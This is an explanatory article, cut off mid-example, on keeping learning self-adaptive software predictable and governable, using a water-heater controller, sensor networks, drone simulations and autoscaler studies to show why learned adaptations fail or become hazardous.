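# Keeping self-adaptive software that learns predictable and governable

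## What is self-adaptive software, and what changes when it learns?

Self-adaptive software changes its own configuration while it runs so that it keeps meeting its goals when its workload, its surroundings or its own parts change. For example, a cloud service might rent extra servers when traffic rises and give them back when it falls. Human operators used to watch the measurements, work out what had gone wrong and adjust the settings by hand. Self-adaptive software does some of this work for them. Some of it also uses machine learning, so how it does this work changes with experience.

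Researchers have never agreed on a formal definition of self-adaptive software. Petrovska, Erjiage and Kugele (2025), in *Defining Self-adaptive Systems*, reviewed 1,493 papers and found only nine whose main purpose was to define these systems formally. None of the nine definitions is widely used. Several later papers borrow a working definition from a textbook, Weyns's *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* (2020), which has two principles. The external principle is that the system handles change and uncertainty with little or no human help. The internal principle is that the system has two distinct parts: one does the work users want, and the other is a feedback loop that monitors that work and adjusts how the system does it. The internal principle mostly determines which systems qualify. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the example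 of a parcel robot that finds its own way along the sidewalk. If the robot has a single fixed configuration, it is autonomous but not self-adaptive, while an adaptive thermostat can qualify.

The term goes back to a 1997 technical report by Robert Laddaga, and Petrovska and colleagues link the field's growth to that report and to a paper from IBM. In 2001 IBM began a programme called autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. The programme aimed to ease the work of people who administered increasingly complicated computer systems. Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess published its vision in 2003, proposing that a system should configure, optimise, heal and protect itself. Textbooks still repeat these four goals. University researchers then wrote joint roadmaps, and Weyns's outside view draws on a description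 in the 2009 roadmap by Betty Cheng and colleagues. Another paper in the same volume argued that designers should make the feedback loop explicit. A later paper in the series addressed assurance, the problem of showing that a system which changes itself still does what it should.

Industry was building feedback loops in parallel. In *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022) surveyed 184 practitioners in 21 countries. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, takes the survey as evidence that industry applies self-adaptation principles widely. That may slightly overstate their use, since the survey's researchers sent invitations through their own professional networks.

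### A water heater with two feedback loops

A hypothetical water heater, which Diemert and Weber use as their running example, shows how the parts fit together. Water enters a tank at a temperature and a rate that both vary, and leaves at the same rate. An operator chooses the temperature that the outgoing water should have, the setpoint. A controller measures the outflow, takes the difference between setpoint and measurement as the error $e(t)$, and computes the heating power $u(t)$ from it:

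$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Engineers call this a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), and the three constants are its gains. $K_p$ sets how strongly the heater responds to the present error, $K_i$ how strongly it responds to accumulated error, and $K_d$ how much the power eases off when the error is shrinking fast. Large values of $K_p$ and $K_i$ heat the water quickly but tend to make it overshoot the target temperature.

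The tank, the sensor, the heating element and the PID controller make up the managed system, the part that does the work users want. Above it sits the managing system, a second feedback loop that observes the managed system and changes its configuration, here the controller's three gains. Its adaptation goal is for the outflow to reach the new temperature in less than 60 seconds after someone raises the setpoint. The PID controller corrects the temperature all the time, which is ordinary automation as long as its gains stay fixed, and adaptation begins when the managing system changes them.

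The heater can also hurt someone. A hazard is a system state that, under worst-case conditions in the environment, leads to a loss such as an injury. Diemert and Weber define the heater's hazard as outflow above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. This hazard can occur when nobody is near the tap, but it leads to a loss in the worst case, when someone's hand is under the water. Whether a given set of gains is safe depends on the operational domain, which is the range of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work and have shown that it does. For the heater, the domain covers how cold the incoming water may be and how fast it may flow.

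Most descriptions of a managing system follow the MAPE-K loop, in which the system monitors, analyses, plans and executes using shared knowledge. Suppose an owner installs the heater in a northern town, where the water arrives fast and close to freezing. The monitor records the flow and the temperatures in the knowledge, a store that also holds the adaptation goal and a model of the heater. The last few setpoint increases took about 85 seconds, so the analyser finds that the 60-second goal is unmet and draws up adaptation options, which are configurations that the managing system could put in place. The set of options available at a given time is the adaptation space. In one version of Diemert and Weber's heater, this space contains ten sets of gains that engineers fixed beforehand, though Diemert and Weber point out that it could also be a region of the real numbers containing infinitely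 many sets.

The analyser estimates the result of each option, for instance by running the heater model with those gains. The planner picks the option with the best predicted result, such as a set of large gains that suits cold, fast-flowing water. It then works out the adaptation action, which is the series of steps that takes the managed system from its current configuration to the new one. The executor carries out these steps. Monitoring then resumes, and the next setpoint increase shows whether the change helped.

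Each letter names a function, which need not be a separate component. Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems*, note that a designer may combine analysis and planning in a single decision-making component. Execution requires more care than its position as the last step suggests. Weyns describes the classic precaution of changing a component only in a quiescent state, when no activity is going on in it. A heater with water running through it is not quiescent, so the gains have to change while the water flows.

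The loop in this example is also reactive, because it acts only after the heater has missed its goal. A proactive loop would act on a forecast that the heater was about to miss its goal, and forecasting is one of the tasks engineers use machine learning for.

### Where learning enters

Self-adaptive software was not originally meant to learn. In his report, Laddaga looked for a way to make software adaptive without neural networks or genetic programming, by giving it information about its own mission and construction. That information turned out to be hard to write down and slow to use, and Gheibi and colleagues list both problems among the reasons to add learning. Engineers may not know the structure of the system or its surroundings well enough to model them in advance, and rigorously checking every option can take too long while the system is running.

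The mildest use of learning is to estimate a value that a fixed rule then uses. A learner in the heater might predict the next hour's inflow temperature from past weeks, while a rule written by an engineer uses that prediction to pick one of the ten gain sets. A bad prediction makes the rule pick the wrong set, but never one outside the ten. If the rule instead computes the gains from the estimate by a formula, a wildly wrong estimate produces extreme gains unless someone has put limits on the result.

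A learner can also take over the rule itself. The adaptation policy is the mapping from situations to adaptation options, and reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error: apply an option, score the outcome, and lean towards whatever scored well. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of situation $s$ and option $a$, and updates it after every trial:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

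Here $r$ is the score, or reward, and $s'$ is the situation that follows. The constant $\alpha$ sets how far one trial moves the number, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. For the heater, $s$ could be a band of inflow temperature and flow rate, $a$ one of the ten gain sets, and $r$ a score that drops with every second past 60. With twelve such bands there are $10^{12}$ possible policies, whereas the engineer's rule was a single policy. Nobody is going to inspect a trillion policies, so any assurance has to come from the options or from an argument that covers all the policies together. Trial and error also requires the heater to sometimes apply a gain set in conditions for which it has no record of the result.

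A system can go further and change its adaptation logic, which includes its goals, its list of options, the test that the analyser applies and the learning method. Q-learning changes only the numbers in its table and leaves all of these as the engineers wrote them. Weyns describes a modest change of this kind in a health assistance system that uses outside services. An extra layer above the feedback loop tracks which services fail at certain times of day and makes the loop skip them for a while. His model also allows larger changes to the managing system, such as a bug fix or a new goal, but people trigger those. Software that makes such changes by itself is self-improving in a stronger sense. No table drawn up before release bounds what it may come to do, and a limit on it holds only if the software cannot edit that limit.

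Diemert and Weber argue that using learning does not always make safety harder to show. They sort adaptations into four types by what engineers can show about them and when, and learning is not among the criteria. A learner that chooses among gain sets, each of which engineers have shown to be safe across the whole operational domain, can make the heater slow but not dangerous. This holds only if switching between sets is also safe, which their scheme lists as a separate obligation. A learner that generates the weights of a new neural-network controller while the heater runs offers no such assurance, because nobody has examined the controller it is about to install. Diemert and Weber have tried the scheme only on the heater, and they say this is not enough to validate it.

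The detailed counts of how often self-adaptive software uses learning are old. Gheibi and colleagues found 109 studies in a search that ran to May 2020, 72% of them from 2015 to 2019. In 36 of the studies, the learner updated or changed adaptation rules or policies. Most of the others used learning to supply the loop with forecasts of resource use (23 studies), up-to-date models (18), a shorter list of options (16) or warnings of anomalies (12). All 109 studies use learning, so the figures show growth but not what share of the field uses it.

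Generative AI came late to research on self-adaptation. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 5,874 papers on generative models from leading conferences up to June 2024, and only three came from the two conferences in the search that are devoted to self-adaptation. The newest review, *Control Loop Patterns for AI enabled Systems A Systematic Review*, appeared at a software architecture conference in September 2026. It covers 52 studies of feedback loops in AI-enabled systems, including loops for continuous evaluation and retraining. Because it starts from systems that already contain AI, it also cannot show what share of self-adaptive systems learn. *Engineering Software Systems with Self-Adaptation and Machine Learning*, a thesis from KU Leuven, refers to "widespread use", which fits the growth in the older counts. None of these works shows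 how many deployed systems learn.

### Ineffective and hazardous adaptations

An adaptation is ineffective when it has no effect, too little effect or a negative effect on its goal. It is hazardous when it causes or contributes to a hazardous state in the managed system, during or after the change. The heater can have either problem without the other.

If the managing system slightly raises the gains of the earlier heater, which needs 85 seconds, the next setpoint increase takes 78 seconds and the water never gets hotter than 65 °C. This adaptation is ineffective because it misses the 60-second goal, but it is harmless. If the setpoint is 85 °C and the managing system installs very large gains, the water reaches 85 °C after 35 seconds, keeps climbing to 93 °C and stays above 90 °C for four seconds before it settles. Although this adaptation is hazardous, it meets the goal, and a learner whose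 reward counts only the time to setpoint would rate those gains highly and be more likely to choose them again.

The words "during the change" matter because Diemert and Weber call an adaptation safe only if its options and its actions are both safe, and a safe option can be carried out through an unsafe action. Suppose the new gains are harmless once the heater has settled, but the executor writes a much larger $K_i$ while the controller still holds a large accumulated error. The integral term is $K_i$ times that error, so the heating power jumps at once, and the water may pass 90 °C before the controller recovers.

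How distinct the two kinds of failure are depends on the adaptation goal. The heater's goal concerns speed. If the designers had made "stay below 90 °C" an adaptation goal, an adaptation could be hazardous because it failed to serve that goal.

### Predictability and governability

Predictability is the degree to which people can bound the system's future adaptations and their effects, even if they don't know which change will come next. For example, an engineer can't say which of ten gain sets the heater will be using in January, but can say that it will be one of the ten and what each does to the water. Governability is the ability of the people responsible for the system to see, limit, reverse and stop the changes it makes to itself.

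The ten-set heater would be predictable but close to ungovernable if it were a sealed unit in a hotel basement with no log, no display to show which set is active, and no way to lock one set in. Its engineers tested every set across the whole operational domain, so its behaviour is about as predictable as adaptive behaviour gets. But if the maintenance manager thinks the most aggressive set raises the electricity bill too much, the only remedy is to cut the power.

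The reverse is possible in the version where Diemert and Weber replace the PID controller with a neural network. The managing system changes the network's weights and number of layers, and installs a candidate once it has passed a suite of simulations. Nobody can list the networks that might result. Suppose the managing system also logs every new network, keeps the old one, waits for the hotel staff's approval before each swap, and restores the old one whenever they ask. The staff would then have authority over changes whose content they could not foresee. Weyns describes such an approval step, in which a managing system checks with a stakeholder before it reconfigures against a suspected threat.

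However, people take time to exercise that authority. A manager can take a day to approve a new network and can order the old one back the next morning, but the heater can become dangerous in two seconds.

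## Why do learned adaptations turn out ineffective?

*Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) traces ineffective adaptations to what developers did not know when they wrote the system's rules. A learner can fill in some of that knowledge while the system runs, but learning also adds causes of failure that fixed rules don't have. The learner's predictions contain errors, it has to try options to learn about them, its past choices affect the data it collects, and the quantity it learns sometimes makes little difference to the goal.

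### A small error between two close options

Suppose the managing system of a wireless sensor network must keep packet loss, the share of messages that never arrive, below 10%. Option A actually loses 9% of packets and option B loses 11%, but the system can only use a learned predictor, whose errors reach 1.5 points in either direction. If it predicts 10.3% for A and 9.7% for B, both predictions are within its normal accuracy. The analyser nevertheless rejects A for exceeding the limit, and the planner installs B, whose actual packet loss is too high.

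How often this happens depends on the selection rule. Suppose the errors are independent and every value between −1.5 and +1.5 points is equally likely. If the planner picks the option with the lowest predicted loss, it chooses B over A only when the two errors together close a gap of 2 points, which happens in 1 case in 18. Now suppose it picks the option that uses the least energy among those with a predicted loss under 10%, and B uses less energy than A. It then chooses B over A whenever the predictor underestimates B's loss by more than one point, which happens in 1 case in 6. With ten energy-saving options that all lose 11%, the chance that at least one has a predicted loss under 10% rises to 84%, because each option adds another chance of a large enough underestimate, and the rule favors the options whose losses are underestimated.

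The same predictor would always distinguish an option at 4% from one at 14%. Its average error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close the options are to the limit.

### From prediction error to decision error

A real network has thousands of options, and a learner often only narrows them down before a slower, more careful method chooses one. *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) works out how much the learner's error worsens the result in this setup. It tests DeltaIoT, a sensor network whose managing system adjusts communication paths to minimise packet loss, with 4,096 options in every cycle. A linear regression predicts the packet loss of each option, and the managing system discards those above a cut-off. A statistical model checker then estimates the loss of the remaining options by simulating a model of the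 network many times, and the managing system picks the option with the lowest estimate.

The model checker has an error of its own. Its estimate lies within $\kappa$ of the true packet loss with confidence $1-\alpha$. To find out what the regression adds, Gheibi and colleagues start from a standard result in learning theory, which limits the error on new options given the error on the training data:

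$$r \le r_e + \delta, \qquad \delta = (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{d\left(\ln\frac{2m}{d}+1\right)-\ln\frac{\eta}{4}}{m}}$$

Here $r_e$ is the mean squared error over $m$ training examples, $r$ is the expected squared error on new ones, and $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest possible squared errors. The number $d$ measures how flexible the learner is; for linear regression it is the number of inputs plus one. The designer chooses $\eta$, the accepted risk that the inequality fails. The term $\delta$ shrinks with more examples and grows with a more flexible learner.

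The training examples come from the model checker, so their labels are also off by up to $\kappa$. This replaces $r_e$ with a measured value $r'_e$ and widens $\delta$ to $\delta' = \delta + 2U\kappa$, where $U$ is the largest possible packet loss.

The cut-off can also throw away the best option. That does limited harm if a near-best option survives, meaning one whose true loss is within $\sqrt{r}$ of the best. If each of $n$ near-best options survives with probability at least $p$, then at least one survives with probability at least $1-(1-p)^n$. In the paper's example the cut-off is 10%, the best prediction is 7% and the expected error is 5 points, so $p = (10-7)/(2 \times 5) = 0.3$. With 25 near-best options the probability is above 0.99. Lowering the cut-off to 8% brings $p$ down to 0.1 and the probability to 0.93. (The paper prints 0.96 here, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

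Put together, the error limit for the chosen option grows from $\kappa$ to

$$\sqrt{r'_e + \delta'} + \kappa$$

and the confidence falls from $1-\alpha$ to $(1-\eta)(1-\alpha)^2\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)$. With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, that is a fall from 90% to 81% at the very best.

The network then ran for 200 cycles, with the first 30 used only for training. In the remaining cycles, packet loss with the option chosen from the reduced set was between 0 and 10.4 points higher than with the best of all 4,096 options, and 2.1 points higher on average. That average is about the difference between options A and B above, so it can easily push a network's packet loss over a 10% limit.

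These errors stayed within the theoretical bound, but the bound looks very loose. If packet loss can range from 0 to 100 and each of the 30 training cycles supplies 4,096 examples, $\delta'$ is roughly 1,000, and its square root alone is more than 30 points of packet loss. A smaller $U$ would tighten the bound. The derivation also assumes that training examples are independent, but measurements from one running network are not. It further assumes that the learner keeps or discards each near-best option independently, but a regression that misjudges one configuration will probably misjudge similar ones in the same direction. The form of the bound is still useful because it shows that a careful verifier can't recover an option that the learner has already discarded.

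### Learning by trying bad options

The regression in DeltaIoT could train on every option's estimated loss, but a trial-and-error learner gets data only on the options it has tried. The water heater has ten gain sets and twelve bands of inflow conditions, so trying each set once in each band takes 120 trials. If people raise the setpoint twice a day, that takes at least two months, and near-freezing water may only arrive in winter. In many of those trials, someone waits longer than necessary for hot water, because the learner identifies slow gain sets by using them.

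Metzger and colleagues point out that these trials have real consequences because they happen in the live system. They describe a web application that must respond within 500 milliseconds. A developer's rule switches off the search feature when more than 1,000 people are using the application, but this is not enough. The combination that works keeps search on, turns recommendations off and reduces logging to the minimum, and a learner that picks combinations at random needs six attempts to find it. Ten optional features that can be switched on or off independently already give 1,024 combinations.

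Their remedy uses a feature model, a tree that records which features are mandatory, optional or alternatives, along with constraints such as "recommendations need at least medium logging". The learner tries the sub-features of one parent before moving to unrelated parts of the tree, instead of exploring at random. The researchers tested this on four real systems by choosing a random target performance value and counting the configurations the learner tried before reaching it.

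The better of the two orderings reduced the number of trials by only 7.2% on average. The largest reduction was 18.8%, from 186 to 151 trials out of 360 configurations, on a database system whose feature tree is five levels deep. On a compiler whose tree has a single level, trials barely fell, from 506 to 503 out of 1,024. Even on the database system, the learner tried 42% of all configurations before reaching its goal. That share is high partly because the test excluded systems in which many configurations perform alike. A blind search for one item goes through half the list on average, and a looser goal would take fewer trials to reach.

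The same idea helps much more after developers change the software. A learner that compares the old and new feature trees can try the newly added combinations first, drop the ones that no longer exist, and avoid features that have so far appeared only in failures. This cut the number of trials by 64.6% on average. Nearly all of the gain came from knowing what had changed, since combining this knowledge with random exploration did almost as well as combining it with ordered exploration. In a cloud data centre manager running a month-long workload of 10,000 tasks, the approach used 12.0% less energy and 74.3% fewer virtual machine migrations than random exploration. After the first of four software changes, though, it used 7.9% more energy because the learner had too little history to reuse. The learner can also avoid a feature that used to fail but would work well alongside a new one.

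### Predicting something that hardly matters

An accurate prediction doesn't help if the outcome barely depends on it. Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues found this in a simulated farm (*Online ML Self-adaptation in Face of Traps*, 2023). Drones hover at fixed positions above a field to scare birds away from the crops. They share one charger with fewer slots than there are drones, so each drone must join the queue early enough to reach a slot before its battery dies. It keeps guarding the field while it waits.

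The adaptation rule predicts what a drone's battery level will be after its flight time plus the expected waiting time. If that level is below a safety threshold, the drone joins the queue. The battery drains at a constant rate, so the hard part is estimating the waiting time, and the researchers used a neural network for this. They ran the simulation with a constant guess to collect data, trained the network on the data, ran the simulation again with the network in place, and repeated this several times. They compared the network with two constant waiting times, 0 time steps (no waiting) and 100 (long enough to drain a battery).

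| Drones at start | Waiting-time estimate | Crop damage | Surviving drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | constant 0 | 32% | 7.7 |
| 12 | constant 100 | 81% | 12.0 |
| 12 | neural network | 24% | 11.3 |
| 16 | constant 0 | 17% | 11.1 |
| 16 | constant 100 | 34% | 14.5 |
| 16 | neural network | 13% | 13.8 |
| 20 | constant 0 | 14% | 12.3 |
| 20 | constant 100 | 32% | 13.5 |
| 20 | neural network | 14% | 12.8 |

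A constant of 0 makes drones queue too late, so the queue overfills and batteries run out. A constant of 100 makes them queue so early that they spend their time charging while the birds eat. With 12 drones, the network avoids most of both problems, but Töpfer and colleagues found that always guessing about 35 time steps did comparably well on both measures. They would have missed this if they had compared the network only with constants of 0 and 100. They saw similar results in several other versions of the simulation.

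The constant works because the rule depends little on the prediction's accuracy. A hovering drone drains its battery steadily and always has the same distance to fly, so a constant waiting time amounts to a fixed battery level at which the drone joins the queue. Setting that level sensibly provides most of the benefit. The researchers' own explanation is that the outcome depends on a long series of decisions and on the state of everything else on the farm, so the error in any one waiting-time prediction is only weakly related to how many drones survive. The waiting time also depends on what the other drones will do later, which the network cannot observe.

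Learning did better in a second scenario, where the managing system had to decide when to charge drones and when to keep them over the field. Bird attacks followed a daily pattern, with a large peak around 9 AM and a smaller one around 3 PM. A rule that used only the current number of birds left 34.7% damage, even after the researchers searched for its best parameters. Adding a learned forecast of the number of birds 150 minutes ahead reduced this to 25.6%. The forecast matters a great deal because a drone that charges before the peak is available during it. But the pattern repeats every day, so a fixed charging timetable, which the comparison didn't include, might have done as well.

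The link between a model's accuracy and its results is weak outside drones too. *Accuracy Can Lie* (Chen, Gong and Chen, 2025) studied software configuration tuning, where a tool uses a learned model of the software's performance to search for fast settings. The study ran 13,612 cases across 29 systems over 13 months. Depending on the setting, a more accurate model brought no improvement in up to 58% of cases and made the result worse in up to 24%. Using a model did help tuners that kept updating it during the search, in up to 72% of cases. This tuning happens at deployment rather than at run time, but in run-time adaptation, too, a predictor guides the choice among configurations. A model can lower its average error by predicting bad configurations more accurately and still rank the best two in the wrong order. A follow-up, *Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond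 Accuracy* (2025), proposes replacing accuracy with a measure of how useful a model is for the search, and tests this on up to 27,000 cases.

### Training data that the system made itself

The drones' waiting time has another awkward property: it changes when the drones act on a prediction of it. Töpfer and colleagues watched their network swing between two states as a result. When it predicted short waits, drones arrived at the charger late and nearly empty, charging took longer, and the real waits grew. The network trained on those long waits and began to predict them. Drones then arrived early, needed little charging and hardly waited, so the next round of training taught the network to predict short waits again. Each version fitted its training data and was wrong as soon as the drones used it. Training on data from several past rounds instead of only the latest stopped the swings. (Swings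 in the managed system itself can be dangerous, a matter for the next section.)

A battery empties at the same rate whatever anyone predicts, but some quantities change when the system acts on a forecast of them. Designers need to determine which kind they are predicting before they train a model. Ordinary supervised learning is a poor fit for quantities that change in this way, because it learns the old distribution and can't predict how the next adaptation will shift it. Drift from outside the system produces similar errors but calls for different remedies.

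A trial-and-error learner has a similar problem that is harder to notice. If a good gain set happens to score badly on its first trial, the learner tries it less often and so collects little further data that could correct the mistake.

Self-generated data has also caused problems in work on language models. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) studies models that keep updating themselves during use and tests a filter that accepts or rejects each proposed update. On real text from six books, the filter accepted 89 of 113 updates, and the model's predictions improved slightly more than when every update was accepted. On text the model had generated itself, the filter accepted few of the updates. The result on real text shows that the filter does not simply reject everything, which would also look safe on bad data.

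### Other traps in the drone study

Töpfer and colleagues list six traps, including the untested baseline, the weak link between error and outcome, and the self-made training data. Another is that a good estimator may be hard or impossible to design, for instance because the quantity depends on something nobody can measure. A more mundane cause is training data that doesn't match what the rule needs. Their first battery predictor performed badly because its training data included drones that had charged during the predicted period, so it learned to predict "battery level after this time" when the rule needed "battery level after this time without charging". Excluding those drones from the training data fixed the problem.

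They also warn against using learning for things that are too random to predict or too simple to need it. For battery level, a one-line formula based on a drone's power consumption in flight did about as well as the neural network. The same formula did worse when it used the lower power consumption of hovering, and could have stranded drones on the way to the charger, so expert knowledge also needs testing.

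The last trap is following textbook advice without experimenting. A neural network should have been able to learn the daily bird pattern from the time of day, but the researchers couldn't get one to work and switched to a much simpler method that averages the most similar past cases. In the charging scenario, changing the network's output function improved results on the farm without necessarily making the predictions more accurate.

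### Baselines that expose an ineffective learner

The test that revealed the problem with the drones takes the least effort. Engineers replace the learned value with the best constant they can find and compare how well each meets the system's goal. For the heater, this means fixing the gains at the best single set and measuring how long setpoint increases take. Where a simulator can supply the true future value, engineers can also run the rule with perfect forecasts. If even perfect forecasts barely improve the outcome, no learner will improve it much.

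Another test is to freeze the learner and see whether its updates help. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) re-examined a learned autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues, which adds and removes copies of a service as demand changes. The frozen version had a cost of 608.9 units, against 204.1 for the version that kept learning, so the updates clearly mattered. This doesn't show that the learner beats an ordinary rule, and it did much less well in that comparison.

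The rule in question is the one that operators actually use. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system for running such services, comes with an autoscaler that computes

$$\text{desired copies} = \left\lceil \text{current copies} \times \frac{\text{current load}}{\text{target load}} \right\rceil$$

so four copies at 75% load with a 50% target become six. The real controller also ignores small deviations and waits before it removes copies. Rossi's simulator came with a cruder threshold rule that has no such safeguards. Khilji and colleagues compared the learner with both, under normal conditions and under three kinds of disturbance. Positive numbers mean that the learner was cheaper.

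| Condition | Advantage over the crude rule | Advantage over the Kubernetes-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Measurements 10 seconds old | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Some requests take very long | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Tampered observations | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The learner's 965-unit advantage arose because the crude rule swung between the minimum and maximum number of copies when its measurements were stale. Against the Kubernetes-style rule, the learner kept a small lead with stale measurements and lost in every other condition. Across eight configurations of that rule, the learner's lead with stale measurements never exceeded 62 units. These results come from simulation, which leaves out much of what makes production systems hard to manage, but they show how much a learner's measured advantage can depend on the choice of baseline.

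*ScaleBench* (Wang, Alam and Ullah, 2026) compared autoscalers on a tiny but real cluster. Under the standard Kubernetes autoscaler with a 50% target, 1.00% of requests exceeded the 500-millisecond limit. Under PBScaler, a research autoscaler guided by a learned predictor of such violations, 29.50% did, even though it was running many copies. It evidently added them where they did not relieve the bottleneck. The test covered one shopping application under one 36-minute workload, and the researchers had to repackage and retrain PBScaler themselves, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings.

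Newer managing systems built on language models need the same scrutiny. *POLARIS* (2025) tested one on a simulated website, where its best variant scored a total utility of 5,445. That is about twice the 2,647 of a simple reactive rule, but only about 1% more than the 5,378 of Cobra, an earlier adaptive method without a language model. Two of the four full variants scored below Cobra, and all four had a higher share of late responses. *POLARIS* also took the Cobra figure from an earlier study instead of rerunning Cobra alongside the new system.

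Some learned adaptations do work. Decima, a learned scheduler for computing jobs, beat a stronger scheduler than any in its released code in all four conditions that Khilji and colleagues tried. They could not check its published 21% improvement because the released code lacks the baselines behind that figure. Decima's margin over the strongest scheduler in that code was 3.0%. *KIS-S* (2025) reports that an autoscaler trained entirely in simulation consistently beat threshold rules. Its results were best on predictable traffic, such as periodic or ramping loads, and only moderate on spikes and random traffic.

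Testing under a single condition can make a learned adaptation look better or worse than it is. In 24 of 30 paired runs with a short measurement delay, Decima performed worse than a scheduler that never reallocates anything. With longer delays, Decima performed much better than that scheduler.

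## How does an adaptation become hazardous?

An adaptation can cause a hazardous state in four ways. The option may be unsafe. The option may be safe while the action that installs it is not. A series of changes may make the feedback loop unstable even though each change looks reasonable. A decision may be sound when the managing system makes it but wrong by the time it takes effect, because of a delay or because a second loop has changed something in the meantime. Diemert and Weber define a safe adaptation in terms of the option and the action. Instability and bad timing need separate attention, because an engineer can check every option and every action on its own and still miss them.

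### Unsafe options and unsafe transitions

In one version of the water heater, Diemert and Weber attach conditions to each gain set. The heater starts with a cautious set that engineers have shown to be safe for a wide range of inflow. Set 9 has large gains and has been shown to be safe only when the incoming water is fast and colder than 2 °C. The managing system may install set 9 once a long run of measurements has confirmed both conditions. If the water then warms up in spring, or a new pipe upstream slows the flow, the heater may still be using set 9, which nobody has shown to be safe in the new conditions.

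Prediction errors can also lead the planner to choose an unsafe option. If it takes the fastest gain set with a predicted peak under 90 °C, it will favour sets whose peaks the learner underestimates, as with packet loss in the sensor network. A two-degree underestimate is harmless for a set that peaks at 70 °C, but it can cause the planner to accept a set that peaks at 91 °C.

If the executor raises $K_i$ while the controller still holds a large accumulated error, the heating power jumps, which makes the transition unsafe. With an accumulated error of 200 degree-seconds, raising $K_i$ from 0.05 to 0.25 kilowatts per degree-second lifts the integral part of the power from 10 to 50 kilowatts. Control engineers avoid the jump by rescaling the accumulated error at the same moment, here dividing it by five, a technique called bumpless transfer.

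The three gains also have to change together. If the executor writes them one after another, the heater briefly runs on a mixture of old and new gains. Ten sets allow 90 possible moves from one set to another, and each move passes through two mixtures, so up to 180 untested combinations can briefly occur. Writing all three gains between two controller calculations solves this for the heater, but the problem is harder to solve in larger software. Weyns, Schmerl and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning*, point out that control theory deals most naturally with single actions, such as setting one value. Adapting software often requires a sequence of changes, which takes time and may need careful synchronisation with the running system.

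### A gain that can only rise

Instability is easiest to see in a very small adaptive controller. Control engineers call the thing under control the plant. Let $x$ be the plant's distance from its target, and let it obey

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + u$$

where $u$ is the control signal and $a$ is a positive constant that the designer does not know. Without control, $x$ grows. With $u = -kx$, the equation becomes $dx/dt = (a-k)x$, so $x$ shrinks as long as the gain $k$ is larger than $a$. Since $a$ is unknown, the designer lets the controller find a large enough gain for itself:

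$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma x^2$$

The gain rises while there is an error and stops rising when the error is gone. A short proof shows that this works in the ideal case. Pick any number $k^*$ larger than $a$ and define

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2\gamma}$$

Differentiating $V$ and substituting the two equations gives $dV/dt = (a-k^*)x^2$, which is never positive. $V$ therefore can't grow, so $x$ and $k$ stay bounded, and $x$ tends to zero.

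The proof assumes that nothing disturbs $x$. Real measurements contain noise, so $x^2$ never stays at zero, and the rule has no way to lower the gain because $\gamma x^2$ is never negative. Take $\gamma = 1$ and a mean square signal of 0.01, so that $k$ rises by 0.01 per second. If the gain starts at 2 and the loop becomes unstable at 10, it gets there in $8/0.01 = 800$ seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Control engineers call this parameter drift. (It is a different thing from the drift in data that makes a learned model less accurate.)

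These numbers are invented and assume a constant signal level. In some systems, a higher gain also damps the signal. If $a = 1$ and random disturbances act on the plant itself, the mean square of $x$ falls in proportion to $1/(k-a)$, so the drift slows but never stops, and the same climb takes about 4,000 seconds.

The limit of 10 comes from dynamics that the designer left out of the equations. For example, if $a = 1$ and the control signal reaches the plant 0.15 seconds late, the loop is stable only for gains between 1 and about 10. An operator would see nothing alarming until the gain nears that limit, and the rising gain may even improve the control for a while. Past the limit, $x$ oscillates with growing amplitude, so $x^2$ grows and the rule raises the gain even faster.

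A leak term is one repair:

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma x^2 - \sigma k$$

With $\sigma = 0.002$ and the signal level still at 0.01, the gain settles where $0.01 = 0.002k$, which is at 5. It rises slowly, from 2 to about 4.4 in 800 seconds. The leak is a drawback in quiet periods because it keeps lowering the gain when there is no error to raise it. If the noise stopped, the gain would fall from 5 to 1 in roughly another 800 seconds. With $a = 1$, the controller would then no longer stabilize the plant, and $x$ would grow until the error raised the gain again.

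Two other classical repairs require the designer to know different things. A dead zone stops the adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a threshold, so ordinary noise no longer moves the gain. To set the threshold, the designer has to know how large ordinary noise is. Projection keeps the gain inside a fixed interval, say from 1.5 to 8, whatever the adaptive rule computes. It protects the plant only if the whole interval is safe, so the designer has to know roughly where the stability limit lies. In the vocabulary of self-adaptive software, projection bounds the adaptation space.

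Adaptive control had stability proofs before these repairs became standard practice. In the 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues simulated adaptive controllers that had been proven stable for a first-order plant, like the equation above. They added two fast, well-damped modes to the plant that a designer might reasonably ignore, and the controllers became unstable under sinusoidal inputs or persistent disturbances. The proofs were correct, but they assumed that the designer knew the plant's order, and no designer knows every fast mode of a real machine.

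### Switching between stable settings

Limits on each gain set do not rule out instability either, because the act of switching can add energy. Consider a system with two state variables and two configurations, described by the matrices

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 1 \\ -10 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 10 \\ -1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

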